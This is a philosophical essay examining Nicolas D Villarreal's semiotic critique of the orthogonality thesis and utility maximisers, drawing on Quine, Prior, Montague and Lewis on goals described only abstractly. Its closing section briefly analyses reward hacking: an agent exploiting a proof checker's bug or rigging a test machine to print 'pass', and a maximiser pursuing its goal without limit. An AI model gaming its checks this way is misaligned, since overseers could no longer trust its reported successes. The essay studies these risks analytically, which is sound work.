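Mazeika and colleagues could test language models' choices against a utility function because they had written down all 500 outcomes beforehand. Someone whose goal is to find a theory of quantum gravity can't write the theory down beforehand, because they would then already have it. The LessWrong critic, Nicolas D Villarreal, developed his objection about goals of this kind over five posts between June 2024 and July 2025. He writes about AI and political economy on his blog, *Pre-History of an Encounter*.

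Villarreal first criticized the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He argued that an agent builds its goal out of the same concepts as its knowledge, so a more intelligent agent will not have quite the same goal as a less intelligent one. Three days later he applied this idea to Yudkowsky's essay on dominated strategies.

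### Signs that stand for things and signs that stand for other signs

Villarreal takes his vocabulary from semiotics, the study of signs and symbols. A sign pairs a signifier, such as the word "apple", with what it stands for, called the signified. A child who hears the word while someone points at an apple can't tell whether it means this particular apple, its colour or its shape. The child has to hear it in many situations before connecting it with apples in general.

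A first-order sign stands directly for something, as "chair" does for a chair and "anger" for the feeling. A higher-order sign stands for at least two other signs. Villarreal's examples include the idea of life and the theory of relativity. Someone who has learned "apple" and "juice" separately can work out what "apple juice" means, so for them the phrase is a higher-order sign. After enough trips to the shop, it becomes simply the name of a drink, which makes it a first-order sign. Villarreal calls this change sign function collapse. From then on, "apple" could come to mean pine cones and "juice" sweat, and the shopper would still know which drink "apple juice" names.

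*Higher Order Signs, Hallucination and Schizophrenia* (November 2024) illustrates both kinds of sign with a small simulation. The program gives letters random numbers, then repeatedly pairs the signs, joining their letters and adding their numbers. If a is 3 and b is 5, then ab is 8. As the pairing continues, the signs cover more of the number line, including numbers that were not in the original sample. In one run, a string of sixteen letters stood for 370. One can work out this number from the original numbers and the rule, but it takes less memory to learn that the string means 370. Villarreal thinks people let signs collapse for the same reason.

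Collapse can cause trouble when the sign is a goal. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as it warms and closes a circuit that switches on the air conditioning. The state "strip bent, cooling on" combines a sign for temperature with a sign for cooling, so it is a higher-order sign. Suppose an agent has this state as its goal and checks for success by measuring the strip and the air conditioner. It could screw the strip into the bent position and attach it to an air conditioner that is already running. The measurements would match the goal, but the strip would no longer indicate the temperature. An agent that kept the original meaning would put a heater next to the thermostat.

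Villarreal gives this example in *the impossibility of a rational intelligence optimizer* to explain Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In his view, the original target was a higher-order sign, and measuring it replaced it with a first-order one.

### Why something new has nothing to collapse to

We can think of 4 as the result of adding 2 and 2, or simply as a particular number. We can collapse the first description into the second because we already know which number the addition gives. Nobody knows which theory fits the description "a theory of quantum gravity", so in Villarreal's words "there's nothing for it to collapse to."

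He makes this point in *galatea and the windup toy*, and adds that we could recognise the theory only by comparing it with other things we know. We may also never find it. He compares the search to running a computer program, since there is no general way to determine in advance whether an arbitrary program will finish.

Together with his earlier posts, this gives the following argument:

1. A goal is a representation inside the agent.
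2. A representation has meaning only by contrast with other representations.
3. A first-order sign cannot represent something that does not yet exist.
4. So a goal to create something new is a higher-order sign.
5. The meaning of a higher-order sign depends on the agent's other signs, which include what it knows.
6. So a goal to create something new is not independent of what the agent knows.

The first two premises come from *a semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*, where Villarreal objects that Bostrom treats an agent's motivation and its final goal as the same thing. He describes a program that learns to find a yellow cheese in a maze. When its makers turn the cheese white, it often goes after yellow objects instead. Its makers rewarded it for reaching cheese, but it learned to connect moving towards yellow with a higher score, and Villarreal counts this learned connection as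 its final goal. He supports premise 2 by arguing that an agent that could not tell the state it wanted from any other would have no reason to act, because its goal would already seem to have been met.

This first post reaches a conclusion like 6 without mentioning the creation of anything new. Villarreal argues that every agent that uses feedback, even a thermostat, has a higher-order goal, because it has to connect a sign for what it does with a sign for what it senses. Any knowledge the agent can use in its plans then changes what the goal means. The simple maze program has no notion of anything outside the maze. If it became superintelligent and worked out that the maze was a game on someone's computer, it would have to recreate the old game to get the yellow cheese back, so its goal would now include building a virtual environment with the cheese in it.

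But if a goal's sign has collapsed, it no longer depends on the signs that once composed it. The shopper does not need to know anything about apples. An agent with detailed enough knowledge of physics and psychology might be able to treat all its goals like this without behaving any differently. Villarreal considers this reply in the October post and answers it with premises 3 and 4. If nobody has found the thing the agent wants, the agent can't fall back on a name learned from examples.

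Premise 3 is too strong. The next paperclip a machine makes doesn't exist yet, but anyone who has seen a paperclip knows what it will be like. Villarreal limits the point about collapse to "unknown novel artifacts", which suggests that the obstacle is ignorance of what the artifact is like rather than its non-existence. A detective looking for an unidentified thief has only a description to go on, like the physicist, even though the thief exists.

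Villarreal's own November post also counts against premise 3. Nobody has met a basilisk, and people can describe one only by combining parts of other animals. Yet he says that "basilisk" is a name that need not call to mind how people put the idea together. He concludes that a first-order sign need not represent anything real.

He could answer that people have already settled what a basilisk is like, whereas nobody knows what the theory of quantum gravity will be. A physicist could name the missing theory today, but the name would not help anyone judge whether a candidate was the right one. That requires a description in terms of other concepts. This argument about recognition supports premise 4 without relying on premise 3, and it also applies to the detective.

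### The commenters' objections

One commenter on the first post said that there need not be a single best state of the world, and that a state has to differ only from some others, not all. The commenter is right about utility functions, which can give the same number to any number of states. Villarreal answered that he meant states as the agent represents them, "compressed however they like", and that an agent must be able to distinguish the states it considers as possible goals. He can accept the commenter's correction, because premise 2 requires only that the goal contrast with something, and "a cure exists" contrasts with "no cure exists".

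The same commenter also argued that signs do not have a fixed order. Some fields of mathematics treat real numbers as basic objects, while others define them through relations among rational numbers. Similarly, one can define "A equals B" to mean that A and B are the same object or that they share every property. If people can express the same thing at either level, whether a goal counts as higher-order may depend more on the chosen definition than on the goal.

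Villarreal replied that these are different signs that share a signifier. They carry different information, because someone can know one without knowing the other. He had already said that "temperature" can be first-order in one context and higher-order in another. This is a good but limited answer. A shopper can know apple juice by name without knowing how it is made, but this means that many goals could be of either order, depending on how the agent represents them. To show that some goals must be higher-order, Villarreal needs the case where no first-order sign is available, and in his reply he quoted the passage about quantum gravity.

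The most serious objection concerns premise 5. The commenter suggested that new knowledge might change how the goal's sign relates to other signs without changing its meaning. Another commenter made a similar point about observers, who could say that the smarter of two agents has a richer conception of its goal without having to say that it has a different goal. This commenter added that, for safety, people care about how they would describe an agent's goal rather than how complicated the goal is inside the agent. Villarreal answered that the meaning of a sign depends on what we associate with it, so the human description expresses the goal only at one moment and with our own associations.

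On this view, two physicists who have read different papers have different goals when they both say they want a theory of quantum gravity, even though they might accept the same theory as a success. Whether they have the same goal depends on whether we identify a goal by what would satisfy it or, as Villarreal assumes, by everything the agent associates with it. An agent does need other concepts to represent a goal like this, and conclusion 6 is well supported if it means only that. But it doesn't follow that every relevant piece of knowledge gives the agent a new goal.

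The first commenter also asked which direction goals should change in as agents become more intelligent. Villarreal could not name one, but he expects agents of similar intelligence in similar environments to end up with similar goals, partly because an AI that learns from human language will pick up human associations about what one should do. He calls this a statistical argument and allows for exceptions.

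### The further step to maximisers

Nothing in the six steps mentions a utility function. An agent could have a goal that depends on its other concepts and still rank outcomes by how well they meet it. Villarreal himself takes the further step and argues that a maximiser cannot have such a goal. His reasoning adds three claims:

7. A maximiser has to rank the possible outcomes, and it can rank only first-order signs.
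8. So a maximiser can't have a higher-order sign as its goal.
9. So a maximiser can't aim to create something new, and won't be able to create it when its existing knowledge is not enough.

Villarreal defends claim 7 in the post about Goodhart's law. The agent in Yudkowsky's pizza example cares about two things, money and toppings. To rank its options, one would list every combination of the two in order. He says this turns two first-order codes into one, and each entry has to stand directly for some material state. The relation between the original signs is lost, as it was when the agent screwed down the thermostat's strip. If this is right, a utility function can contain only goals that have already collapsed, so it can't contain a goal to find something unknown, because such a goal can't collapse.

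The October post illustrates this with a story based on the Greek myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his statue, which a goddess brings to life as Galatea. In Villarreal's version, the sculptor is an inventor who builds a clockwork automaton with a plan for an almost unlimited number of situations. He gets tired of winding it up and prays for a living copy. The copy, Galatea, knows everything the automaton knows but can also have higher-order signs as goals.

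The automaton tries to remove her because she gets in its way. She can stop it only by inventing a control system that neither of them knows about, either to control their surroundings better or to take over the automaton's body. Her success is at least possible. Villarreal says the automaton could not do the same to her, because it can't aim at something outside its existing picture of the world. He still considers it dangerous, since what it already knows may be enough to achieve its goal whatever humans discover.

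The story explains the claim but provides little evidence for it. Villarreal's automaton follows plans that its inventor gave it, so it differs from Galatea in its ability to learn as well as in its goals. An agent that maximises utility need not have all its plans in advance. The further step therefore depends on claim 7, which the story assumes without testing.

Villarreal also makes an argument about curiosity. A maximiser needs a utility for each possible state of the world, but it can't list the states it has never thought of, and he asks what value it should give them. Its makers could reward it for exploring, but he expects it to settle for the best option it has found so far unless exploration becomes its final goal. He notes that researchers often train a system in separate phases for exploring and for improving its behaviour. A commenter replied that exploration and play could be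 means to an end, since an agent might explore to gain knowledge that helps it achieve the goals it already has.

As an alternative, Villarreal suggests an agent that comes to value whatever it associates with its rewards, much as people enjoy remembering a pleasant experience. Such an agent would be inconsistent, because almost any activity could become a temporary goal. But forming new associations would itself be rewarding, so the agent would keep exploring. He also thinks it would be less likely to take extreme actions, because they would conflict with many other things it values. He admits that some such agents would get stuck valuing stupid or bad things.

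Villarreal thinks a superintelligence would need goals that a maximiser can't have. He borrows a definition from researchers at Google DeepMind, who call a system open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces new and possible to learn from. They consider open-endedness necessary for superintelligence. Villarreal adds that a system can reliably produce such things only if it aims at them. The DeepMind definition describes only what a system produces, so it doesn't include this condition, and evolution produces new things without aiming at anything.

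### What the objection denies in the dominated-strategy argument

In June 2024, Villarreal largely accepted premise 1 of the dominated-strategy argument, that agents who do not maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. He wrote that an agent with a higher-order goal that has not collapsed will pursue them. He denied premise 2, that sufficiently capable agents will not pursue dominated strategies. He argued that people often do, and that the same habit of mind makes science possible. Scientists kept inventing better thermometers because they wanted to measure temperature itself rather than the reading on a column of mercury, which stops working at high temperatures.

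He also thinks that people value human life because they associate it with things like empathy and intimacy. A hospital administrator like Yudkowsky's Robert might then fund the boy's liver for reasons that aren't captured by the number of lives saved. If Robert's outcomes include everything he cares about, as the definition of an outcome requires, we can't infer from that number alone that his budget is dominated.

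By October, Villarreal had come close to saying this himself. He wrote that higher-order goals seem to leave something on the table only "if we define what we want as 'things that exist.'" If he is right, the agent may not have followed a dominated strategy, because it only appears to lose when we measure its success in things it was not trying to maximise. Its behaviour would then no longer be a reason to reject premise 2. It may not be a reason to reject premise 1 either, because an agent that loses nothing by its own standards may be maximising a utility function that we have described wrongly.

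He answered the argument directly in *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* (2025), which denies premise 1. He takes up Yudkowsky's challenge to Thornley to describe an agent that is incoherent but not dominated. He starts from a model of an agent with three functions. The first sorts raw signals X into categories, Ψ = g(X), as an image classifier sorts pictures into squares and circles. The second builds a model of the world, Ω = f(Ψ), which estimates each category from the others. The third ranks the agent's possible plans.

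Each step takes time, so the agent's model at time t depends on signals it received earlier. This delay rarely matters in everyday life. But the agent can also use its model to imagine signals it has never received, just as someone can picture a frog in their bathroom without having seen one there. The agent may have no idea which imagined signals are likely, and the same plan might rank first, fourth or tenth, depending on which ones turn out to be real.

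Villarreal's example is a scientist who searches for alien life. The search might lead to peaceful contact, an invasion, or a Nobel Prize and nothing else. The scientist ranks these outcomes very differently but thinks the evidence supports them equally well. Villarreal concludes that a scientist who chooses to search is not ranking preferences coherently. But if the scientist wants to search for its own sake, it is hard to say what he or she loses by choosing to do so.

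A plan can be coherent even if its possible outcomes rank far apart. The walker who leaves the umbrella at home might get the best or the worst outcome in the table, but the plan as a whole still has one place in the ranking. Villarreal anticipates this reply and says that the search is not like a lottery, because the scientist has no probabilities to use, and that averaging over the possible outcomes would be arbitrary.

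If he is right about that, the scientist seems to have a preferential gap. Suppose the search leads to either peaceful contact, worth 10, or an invasion, worth −100, while giving up is worth 0. If the chance of an invasion is 1 per cent, searching has an expected utility of 8.9. If the chance is 20 per cent, it has an expected utility of −12. A scientist who can only narrow the chance down to between 1 and 20 per cent might not rank searching against giving up.

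Thornley had already argued that agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies, and his argument doesn't use the theory of signs. A single choice also doesn't show that the scientist will avoid dominated strategies. Jaffray's agent with the urn faced unknown chances too, and it lost a penny. To complete the example, Villarreal would have to say how the scientist makes a series of decisions.

If the scientist simply wants to search, the choice is even easier to describe. A utility function that gives 1 to searching and 0 to everything else fits it, much as Shah's function fitted the twitching robot. Villarreal replies in a footnote that this depends on how finely we divide the scientist's options, and that the scientist's choice may differ from those that would maximize a coherent utility function. But however finely we divide the options, we can give 1 to the one the scientist takes.

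Villarreal adds that making discoveries can protect an agent, because someone who learns a fact first can use it against those who don't know it. This is plausible, but it concerns one agent exploiting another, and a strategy can be dominated even when there is only one agent.

In the comments on *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, a reader asked what the model's last function ranks. The reader had expected the agent to have preferences over states of the world and to use its data only to estimate which state it was in. Villarreal answered that nobody can rank states of the world, only symbolic representations of them. He may be right, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a fixed set of outcomes, which can be representations as well as states of the world.

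## What a desire for something that does not exist is about

We can point at a chair and name it, but Villarreal's argument rests on his claim that we can represent something that doesn't exist yet only through our concepts of other things. Philosophers of language have long argued about similar claims. They usually start from ordinary sentences about wanting, seeking or predicting something, and ask what would make them true.

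### Wanting a particular boat

The sentence "I want a sloop" has two readings, according to W. V. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*. On the relational reading, there is a certain sloop that I want, perhaps one I saw in the harbour:

∃x (x is a sloop, and I want x)

On the notional reading, I have no particular boat in mind and want only "relief from slooplessness":

I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop, and I have x)

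Cohen (2008) points out that the ambiguity looks like a simple matter of whether the symbol ∃x ("there is an x such that") stands outside or inside the wish. For example, someone who wishes for a president might have a particular candidate in mind, or might only want the country to have that form of government.

The notional reading also applies to things that exist. If Ctesias is hunting unicorns, we can't say that there is a unicorn he is hunting, because there are no unicorns. But if Ernest is hunting lions in Africa, it is usually also wrong to say that there is a lion he is hunting, although there are plenty of lions. It would be right if he were after a particular lion, such as one that had escaped from a circus.

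So Quine's distinction differs from Villarreal's distinction between first-order and higher-order signs. The word "sloop" is a first-order sign because people learn it from examples, yet someone can use it to wish for a sloop without wishing for any particular one.

Thoughts about a particular existing thing can also depend on the thinker's other concepts. In Quine's example, Ralph has several times seen a man in a brown hat acting suspiciously, and believes that he is a spy. Ralph has also seen a respected member of the community at the beach, and believes that he is not a spy. Ralph doesn't know that both are the same man, Ortcutt. Quine distinguishes believing that Ortcutt is a spy from believing *of* Ortcutt, however one thinks of him, that he is a spy. Ralph believes of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he isn't, without contradicting himself.

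### Caesar before he was born

The relational formula begins with "there is an x", so it doesn't obviously apply to things that will exist but don't yet. The philosopher Arthur Prior argued in "Identifiable Individuals" (1960) that before a thing exists there are only general facts about it. In his main example, which Adams quotes in *Time and Thisness* (1986), a prophet living long before Caesar and Antony predicts two people. One will be called Caesar and be murdered, and the other will be called Antony and dally with Cleopatra. The prophet then wonders whether the second person will instead be called Caesar and the first Antony.

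Prior calls this "a spurious switch". Both times, the prophet predicted only that someone fitting each description would exist. Once Caesar and Antony have lived, it makes no sense to ask whether they are the two people the prophet meant, or which of the two predictions came true.

Prior also asked when it was possible for Caesar to have had Antony's parents. After Caesar's birth it was too late, and before his birth there was no Caesar for whom it was possible. Ujvári's *Prior on Radical Coming-into-Being* extends this to Caesar's actual parents. Before he existed, it was possible that someone would be born to them, but not possible of Caesar that he would be. Prior compares such a possibility to promising someone a horse without having a specific one in mind, so that giving them any horse would keep the promise. This is much like Quine's notional reading, applied to the future.

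Adams thinks the story about the prophet proves less than it seems to. Perhaps there already were facts about Caesar himself, but the prophet couldn't think about them because nothing about an unborn man could have caused his words. So Adams gives another argument, using his own birth in 1937. Everything that existed in 1935 could have existed even if he had never been born. But a fact about Adams himself, rather than about whoever fits some description, could not have existed without him, so no such fact existed in 1935. He admits this argument relies on the future being open, and will appeal mainly to people who think earlier events don't settle who will be born.

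Caesar doesn't exist now either, but we can surely think about him. Godfrey-Smith, in *Prior and Particulars*, argues that Prior's views about existence, together with some dubious assumptions about knowledge, eventually led Prior to claim that one can really talk only about oneself. Adams avoids this conclusion by holding that what exists now can depend on what existed earlier, but not on what will exist later.

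On the opposing view, we can think about a future individual by naming it in advance. David Kaplan proposed the name "Newman 1" for the first human being born in the twenty-first century. He at first rejected names of this kind and later accepted them. The description determines who the name stands for, but the name doesn't mean the same as the description, because Newman 1 could have been born a few minutes earlier, in the twentieth century.

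This offers another explanation of the prophet's mistake. If "the second person" names whoever fits the second description, the prophet can't then suppose that the second person will fit the first description instead.

Keith Donnellan accepts that "Newman 1" stood for the first child of the century, but denies that having the name allowed anyone to know or believe anything about that child. Suppose the child's parents name him John, and we meet him years later. Donnellan thinks it would be outrageous to tell John that we knew, twenty-five years before his birth, that he would be the first child of the century.

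Adams describes a possible reply. People once knew that the Evening Star was the Evening Star without knowing that it was the Morning Star, although both are Venus. Perhaps we similarly knew that Newman 1 would be the first child of the century without knowing that John would be. Adams leaves this dispute open, but observes that we learn nothing from using the name that we couldn't have learned from the description.

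If a laboratory named its future cure today, philosophers could have the same dispute about it. But the staff would still need a description to recognise the drug, just as physicists would need one to recognise a theory of quantum gravity. Villarreal's third premise, that a first-order sign can't represent what does not yet exist, is therefore partly right, because we have to identify an individual by a description before it exists. But the description can use familiar concepts such as "human being" and "born", which Prior's prophet already has even though he has never met Caesar.

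### Seeking a unicorn

There will presumably never be a unicorn, so we can't say that Ctesias is looking for some future animal. Quine reads "seeks a unicorn" as "strives to find a unicorn", which puts a hidden sentence inside the verb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* gives good evidence for such hidden sentences with verbs like "need". If a physics department needs new computers soon, "soon" applies to an unstated verb, "get". The evidence is weaker for verbs of searching, because when we say the department will shop for computers next year, "next year" has to apply to the shopping itself.

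The logician Richard Montague (1973) instead gave the phrase "a unicorn" a meaning of its own, which could serve as the object of "seeks". Being a unicorn is a first-order property, which individual animals have or lack. In Montague's system, "a unicorn" stands for a second-order property, which other properties have or lack. A property P has this second-order property if at least one unicorn has P:

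A-UNICORN(P) is true if and only if ∃x (x is a unicorn, and x has P)

"A sloop" works the same way. If some sloops are white but none are for sale, then "a sloop" is true of the property of being white and false of the property of being for sale.

Montague takes the object of seeking a unicorn to be the intension of "a unicorn", which is a rule that gives, for each possible world, the properties that some unicorn has in that world. In the actual world, the rules for "a unicorn" and "a griffin" both give no properties, because neither animal exists. If the phrases meant only what they pick out in the actual world, anyone seeking a unicorn would also be seeking a griffin. But the two rules differ, because some possible worlds contain white unicorns and no white griffins. Neither rule requires unicorns or griffins to exist in our world.

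This makes the object of the search a condition rather than an animal. The condition is a property of properties, which may seem an odd thing to seek. Friederike Moltmann's explanation is that someone seeks a unicorn if they find one in every minimal situation in which their search succeeds. Graeme Forbes uses the condition to describe the kind of search rather than its object.

Either way, we have to state the condition carefully. Perseus seeks a mortal gorgon, and philosophers disagree about whether it follows that he seeks a gorgon. One reason for doubt is that he would be in trouble if he found an immortal one. Similarly, a doctor who wants a safe treatment for a disease still has a problem if the only treatment anyone finds is dangerous.

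Montague's condition is higher-order because it is a property of properties. Villarreal uses "higher-order" in a largely unrelated sense, for signs whose meaning depends on their relations to other signs. "A chair" has a second-order meaning in Montague's system, although "chair" is one of Villarreal's examples of a first-order sign. For phrases like "a chair", a later theory by Zimmerman replaces the second-order property with an ordinary one, such as being a unicorn.

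The condition also stays the same whatever the seeker learns. If Ctesias becomes an expert on horses, the same animals in the same possible worlds still count as unicorns. So we can say that his goal hasn't changed, which Villarreal's account gives us no way to say.

However, Montague's theory doesn't account for some differences in how people think of what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thirsty person who thinks that H₂O is a kind of rat poison, and so wants water but not H₂O. If water is H₂O in every possible world, the theory can't distinguish the two desires. To explain what this person will drink, we also need to know how they think of the water, and Villarreal is right that this depends on their other beliefs.

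### Defining something by its role

We can also define a term by describing what the thing it names does. Frank Ramsey suggested a way to treat the new terms of a scientific theory, and David Lewis turned it into a method of definition. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis gives the example of a detective who tells a story about a murder. In the story, X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X had once been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe.

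The listeners understand everything except the three names. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. In Lewis's view, the story defined the names by giving each one a role.

We can write T[x] for a description that uses only words we already understand. Ramsey's version of the theory then says merely that something fits the description, ∃x T[x]. Lewis's definition says that the new term t names the one thing that fits:

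t = the unique x such that T[x]

For "the cure for this disease", T[x] might be "x is a treatment, and patients with the disease who receive x recover, stay well and suffer no serious harm". A researcher who knows what treatments, patients and recovery are can understand the term before anyone has found a cure. The definition is an abstract specification because it describes the role the cure must fill without identifying the substance that fills it.

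If no treatment fits, "the cure" names nothing, like "the moon of Venus". It still has a meaning, because we know what it would name in a world that contained a cure. Lewis says that the term also names nothing if two treatments fit, like "the moon of Mars", because Mars has two moons. But a researcher who found two cures would have succeeded, so the researcher's goal is better expressed by Ramsey's formula, which requires only that at least one treatment fit.

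A treatment might also nearly fit. If the detective's only mistake was to say that Y went to the attic at 11:17 instead of 11:37, Lewis thinks the names should still stand for the three people who come nearest to fitting. We might similarly call a drug the cure even if it failed in a few patients. But the formula doesn't define how close the fit has to be.

A more demanding description doesn't remove these problems. As Lewis notes in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit nothing. If the researcher also requires the cure to be a single cheap tablet, there may be no such cure.

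It may also be unclear which beliefs belong to the definition. Suppose researchers believe that any cure must kill a certain bacterium. This might be part of what they mean by "cure" or only a theory about how a cure would work. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) accepts that such definitions are imprecise, but argues that this doesn't normally make it unclear what the terms refer to. If a drug kills the bacterium and the patients recover, it counts as a cure on either definition. The difference would matter only if patients recovered while the bacterium survived.

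Terms defined this way are good examples of Villarreal's higher-order signs. An agent with no concept of a patient or of recovery couldn't have this goal. But the meaning of "the cure" depends on the concepts in its definition, not on everything the researcher knows. The detective's listeners can work out that X is Plum only because "X" keeps its meaning when they learn more about Plum. Similarly, researchers can learn how the disease spreads and keep looking for the same thing.

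### Four new things

How much an agent has to rely on such a description depends on what is new about the thing it wants. The next paperclip from a machine is a new individual of a familiar kind. The first paperclip was also a new kind of thing, because nobody had made anything like it. Something can also be new to the agent even though it has existed all along.

| What the agent wants | What is new | Must the agent represent it through other concepts? |
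|---|---|---|
| One more paperclip | The individual | No, the concept of a paperclip is enough |
| A house built from finished plans | The individual, and the kind if the design is new | At first, but not once the agent has learned the design |
| The answer to a sum | Only the agent's knowledge of it | Yes, until the agent works it out |
| A theory nobody has conceived | The kind | Yes |

If Prior is right, there are no facts about the next paperclip in particular until the machine makes it. But a desire for another paperclip is notional, so it doesn't need such facts. That is why the paperclip was a counterexample to Villarreal's third premise.

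The client who orders the house may first have to put together an idea of it from walls, stairs and windows. After studying the plans, the client can think of the design directly, just as a shopper comes to think of apple juice as simply a drink. Suppose the builder then uses the plans on two neighbouring plots, and the client had not chosen a plot. Nothing determines which house the client wanted, for the same reason that nothing determines which man the prophet meant. But the client knew in advance what either house would be like, and can recognise both as matching the plans.

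An agent can need a higher-order sign for something that already exists. Someone who wants to know what 48,177 plus 29,636 is may have seen the number 77,813 before, perhaps as the price of a car. But until they do the addition, they can think of it as the answer only through the description "the number that results from adding these two". They are in the same position as Ralph, who knew Ortcutt but didn't recognise him as the man in the brown hat. Montague's theory can't express what someone who hasn't done the addition is missing, because the description and the numeral stand for the same number in every possible world.

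A theory of quantum gravity is the example that best supports Villarreal. Some philosophers would say that theories exist timelessly, as numbers may, so physicists would discover this one rather than create it. The distinction makes little practical difference, because nobody has thought of the theory yet. Physicists can say that it must agree with the tested predictions of both quantum mechanics and general relativity, and must cover cases in which both matter.

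The physicists know less than the person doing the sum, who has a method that is certain to produce the answer. They also know less than Lewis's detective, who has a complete story and needs only to find out which people it is about. The physicists don't have a theory yet. They can say only what it would have to explain, and it may need concepts that nobody has introduced.

A cure for a disease could resemble any of the last three cases. It might be a compound that has been in a laboratory freezer for years, untested on this disease and new only to the researchers. It might be a new molecule that chemists can draw in full before they make it, like the house. Or it might depend on a biological mechanism nobody has conceived of. The researchers can start looking for "a treatment that cures this disease" without knowing which they will find. That description is abstract in every case, so they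 can't tell from its abstractness whether they will have to create anything new.

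## Whether a maximiser can pursue an abstractly described goal

Physicists have only a description of the theory of quantum gravity they are looking for. Villarreal concludes that an agent maximising a utility function could not look for it, because such an agent can rank only signs that stand directly for things. The simplest reply is that the utility function can include the description.

### A utility function built from a description

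Let D be a description and let w be a possible world, meaning one complete way for things to turn out. We can then define

U(w) = 1 if w contains something that fits D, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose D is "an alloy no denser than aluminium and at least as strong as steel at 1,000 °C", and nobody has made such an alloy. A laboratory can afford one of two research plans. The first varies the recipes of known alloys and has a 0.3 chance of producing one that fits D. The second tries untested mixtures and has a 0.5 chance. As with the earlier function for a cure, each plan's expected utility is its chance of success, so a maximiser picks the second, even though it has no name for the alloy and may not know which metals will be in it.

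This function expresses Ramsey's "something fits the description" as a number. It gives the same value to every world with a suitable alloy, whichever alloy that is, so the agent doesn't need a list of candidates, only the probability that a plan leads to one of those worlds. It might estimate that probability from how often similar projects have succeeded. Villarreal doubts that a searcher always has evidence for such an estimate. But that is a problem with the probabilities rather than the description, and someone looking for a lost ring could have it too.

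The maximiser also has a reason to explore. Suppose the furnace for the second plan may be contaminated. The plan has a 0.8 chance of success if the furnace is clean and a 0.2 chance if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely, so its overall chance is 0.5. If the laboratory can test the furnace first for free, it can follow the second plan when the furnace is clean and the first plan when it isn't. Its chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so the maximiser tests the furnace even though its utility function assigns no value to knowledge.

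Villarreal's claim 7 assumes that a maximiser ranks outcomes by listing them. But an agent can store its utility function as a rule instead of a list, and apply the rule to whichever outcome it is considering. The rule for the alloy uses the concepts of density and strength each time it is applied, so the goal keeps its relations to those concepts.

His own example of the thermostat shows how. In *the impossibility of a rational intelligence optimizer*, he writes that an agent uses a higher-order sign correctly if it checks that each of the signs composing it still corresponds to reality. We can write this check into a utility function and compare it with a function that only looks at the final state:

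| Plan | 1 if the strip is bent and the cooling is on | 1 if heat has bent the strip and the strip has switched on the cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Screw the strip into the bent position and attach a running air conditioner | 1 | 0 |
| Put a heater next to the thermostat | 1 | 1 |

A maximiser with the second function puts a heater next to the thermostat. Villarreal says that ordering states of the world doesn't guarantee this result. That is true of the first function, but the second also orders states of the world, if a state includes what caused what. So claim 7 is false as a general claim about maximisers, although it holds for those whose outcomes leave out causes.

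### Recognising a proof without having one

One might still wonder how an agent could recognise something it has never met. Plato's *Meno* presents this as a paradox: if you know what you are looking for, you have no need to look, and if you don't, you won't know when you have found it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used a version of the paradox to argue that scientists must rely on tacit knowledge, which they are aware of but can't make explicit. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that Polanyi's version is easy to defeat. Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed and set out to explain in general why it is false that "if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem".

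Searching for a proof is a clear case of pursuing an abstractly described goal. In a formal system, a proof is a finite list of statements. Each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the last is the statement to prove. A program can check these conditions line by line without containing a proof of anything. A second program can write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and pass each one to the checker. If a proof exists, this search will eventually find it.

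We can give an agent a utility of 1 if it finds a proof of some conjecture before its time runs out, and 0 otherwise. Trying every string would be hopeless, since an alphabet of 30 symbols already allows about 590 trillion strings of length ten. The agent therefore has to choose between search methods by their chance of success, just as the laboratory chooses between its plans. As Villarreal says, it may be impossible to know in advance whether a search will end, but a maximiser needs only an estimate of the chance of finding a proof in the time it has.

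The proof may also define concepts that no mathematician has ever used, and the checker will accept them as long as each step follows the rules. This contradicts Villarreal's claim that a maximiser can't aim to create something when its existing knowledge is not enough.

A theory of quantum gravity is harder to check. The experiments needed to test its new predictions may be impossible to carry out, and physicists may disagree about whether the theory explains anything. A maximiser can still have "physicists have a correct theory of quantum gravity" as its goal, but may never be sure whether it has succeeded.

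### What the description leaves open

The thermostat's two utility functions define success differently, and someone has to decide which one the agent will have. The same choice arises with the proof checker. If the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever the checker accepts its string, a string that exploits a bug in the checker gets the same utility as a real proof. If the agent gets a utility of 1 only for a real proof, it has no reason to exploit a bug it knows about. It may still produce a false proof through a bug it doesn't know about, because the checker is its only way to tell whether a proof is real.

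An agent always depends on instruments, but its utility function doesn't have to be about their readings. Suppose the laboratory's strength-testing machine can be rigged to print "pass". An agent that cares about the alloy will predict that rigging the machine leads to a false reading and no alloy, so it will give that plan a utility of 0. An agent that cares about the reading will give it a utility of 1. Writing down the first function is easy, but training an agent to have it may not be. If the agent's makers reward it whenever the machine prints "pass", they can't tell from its successes alone which of the two functions it has learned.

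A description can also fit cases its author never thought about. The alloy might be strong enough at 1,000 °C but poisonous to touch, or it might fall apart after a minute. U has to give each of these worlds a value, and the words "an alloy at least as strong as steel" may not determine what that value is. Villarreal's maze program has the same problem when the cheese turns white, because until then "go to the cheese" and "go to yellow things" had always given the same instructions. A commenter on *a semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* observed that we can't say which goal the program had without assuming something about what agents are like. What the description covers may also change as the agent learns.

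Finally, the agent may not stop when it has made the alloy. Suppose its tests leave it 98 per cent sure that the first batch fits the description. A second batch, made in a different furnace, would halve the remaining doubt, and so would each batch after that. The chance that at least one batch fits would rise from 0.98 to 0.99, then to 0.995, and so on. U gives no weight to the metal or time used, so the maximiser prefers to keep going, however small the gain.

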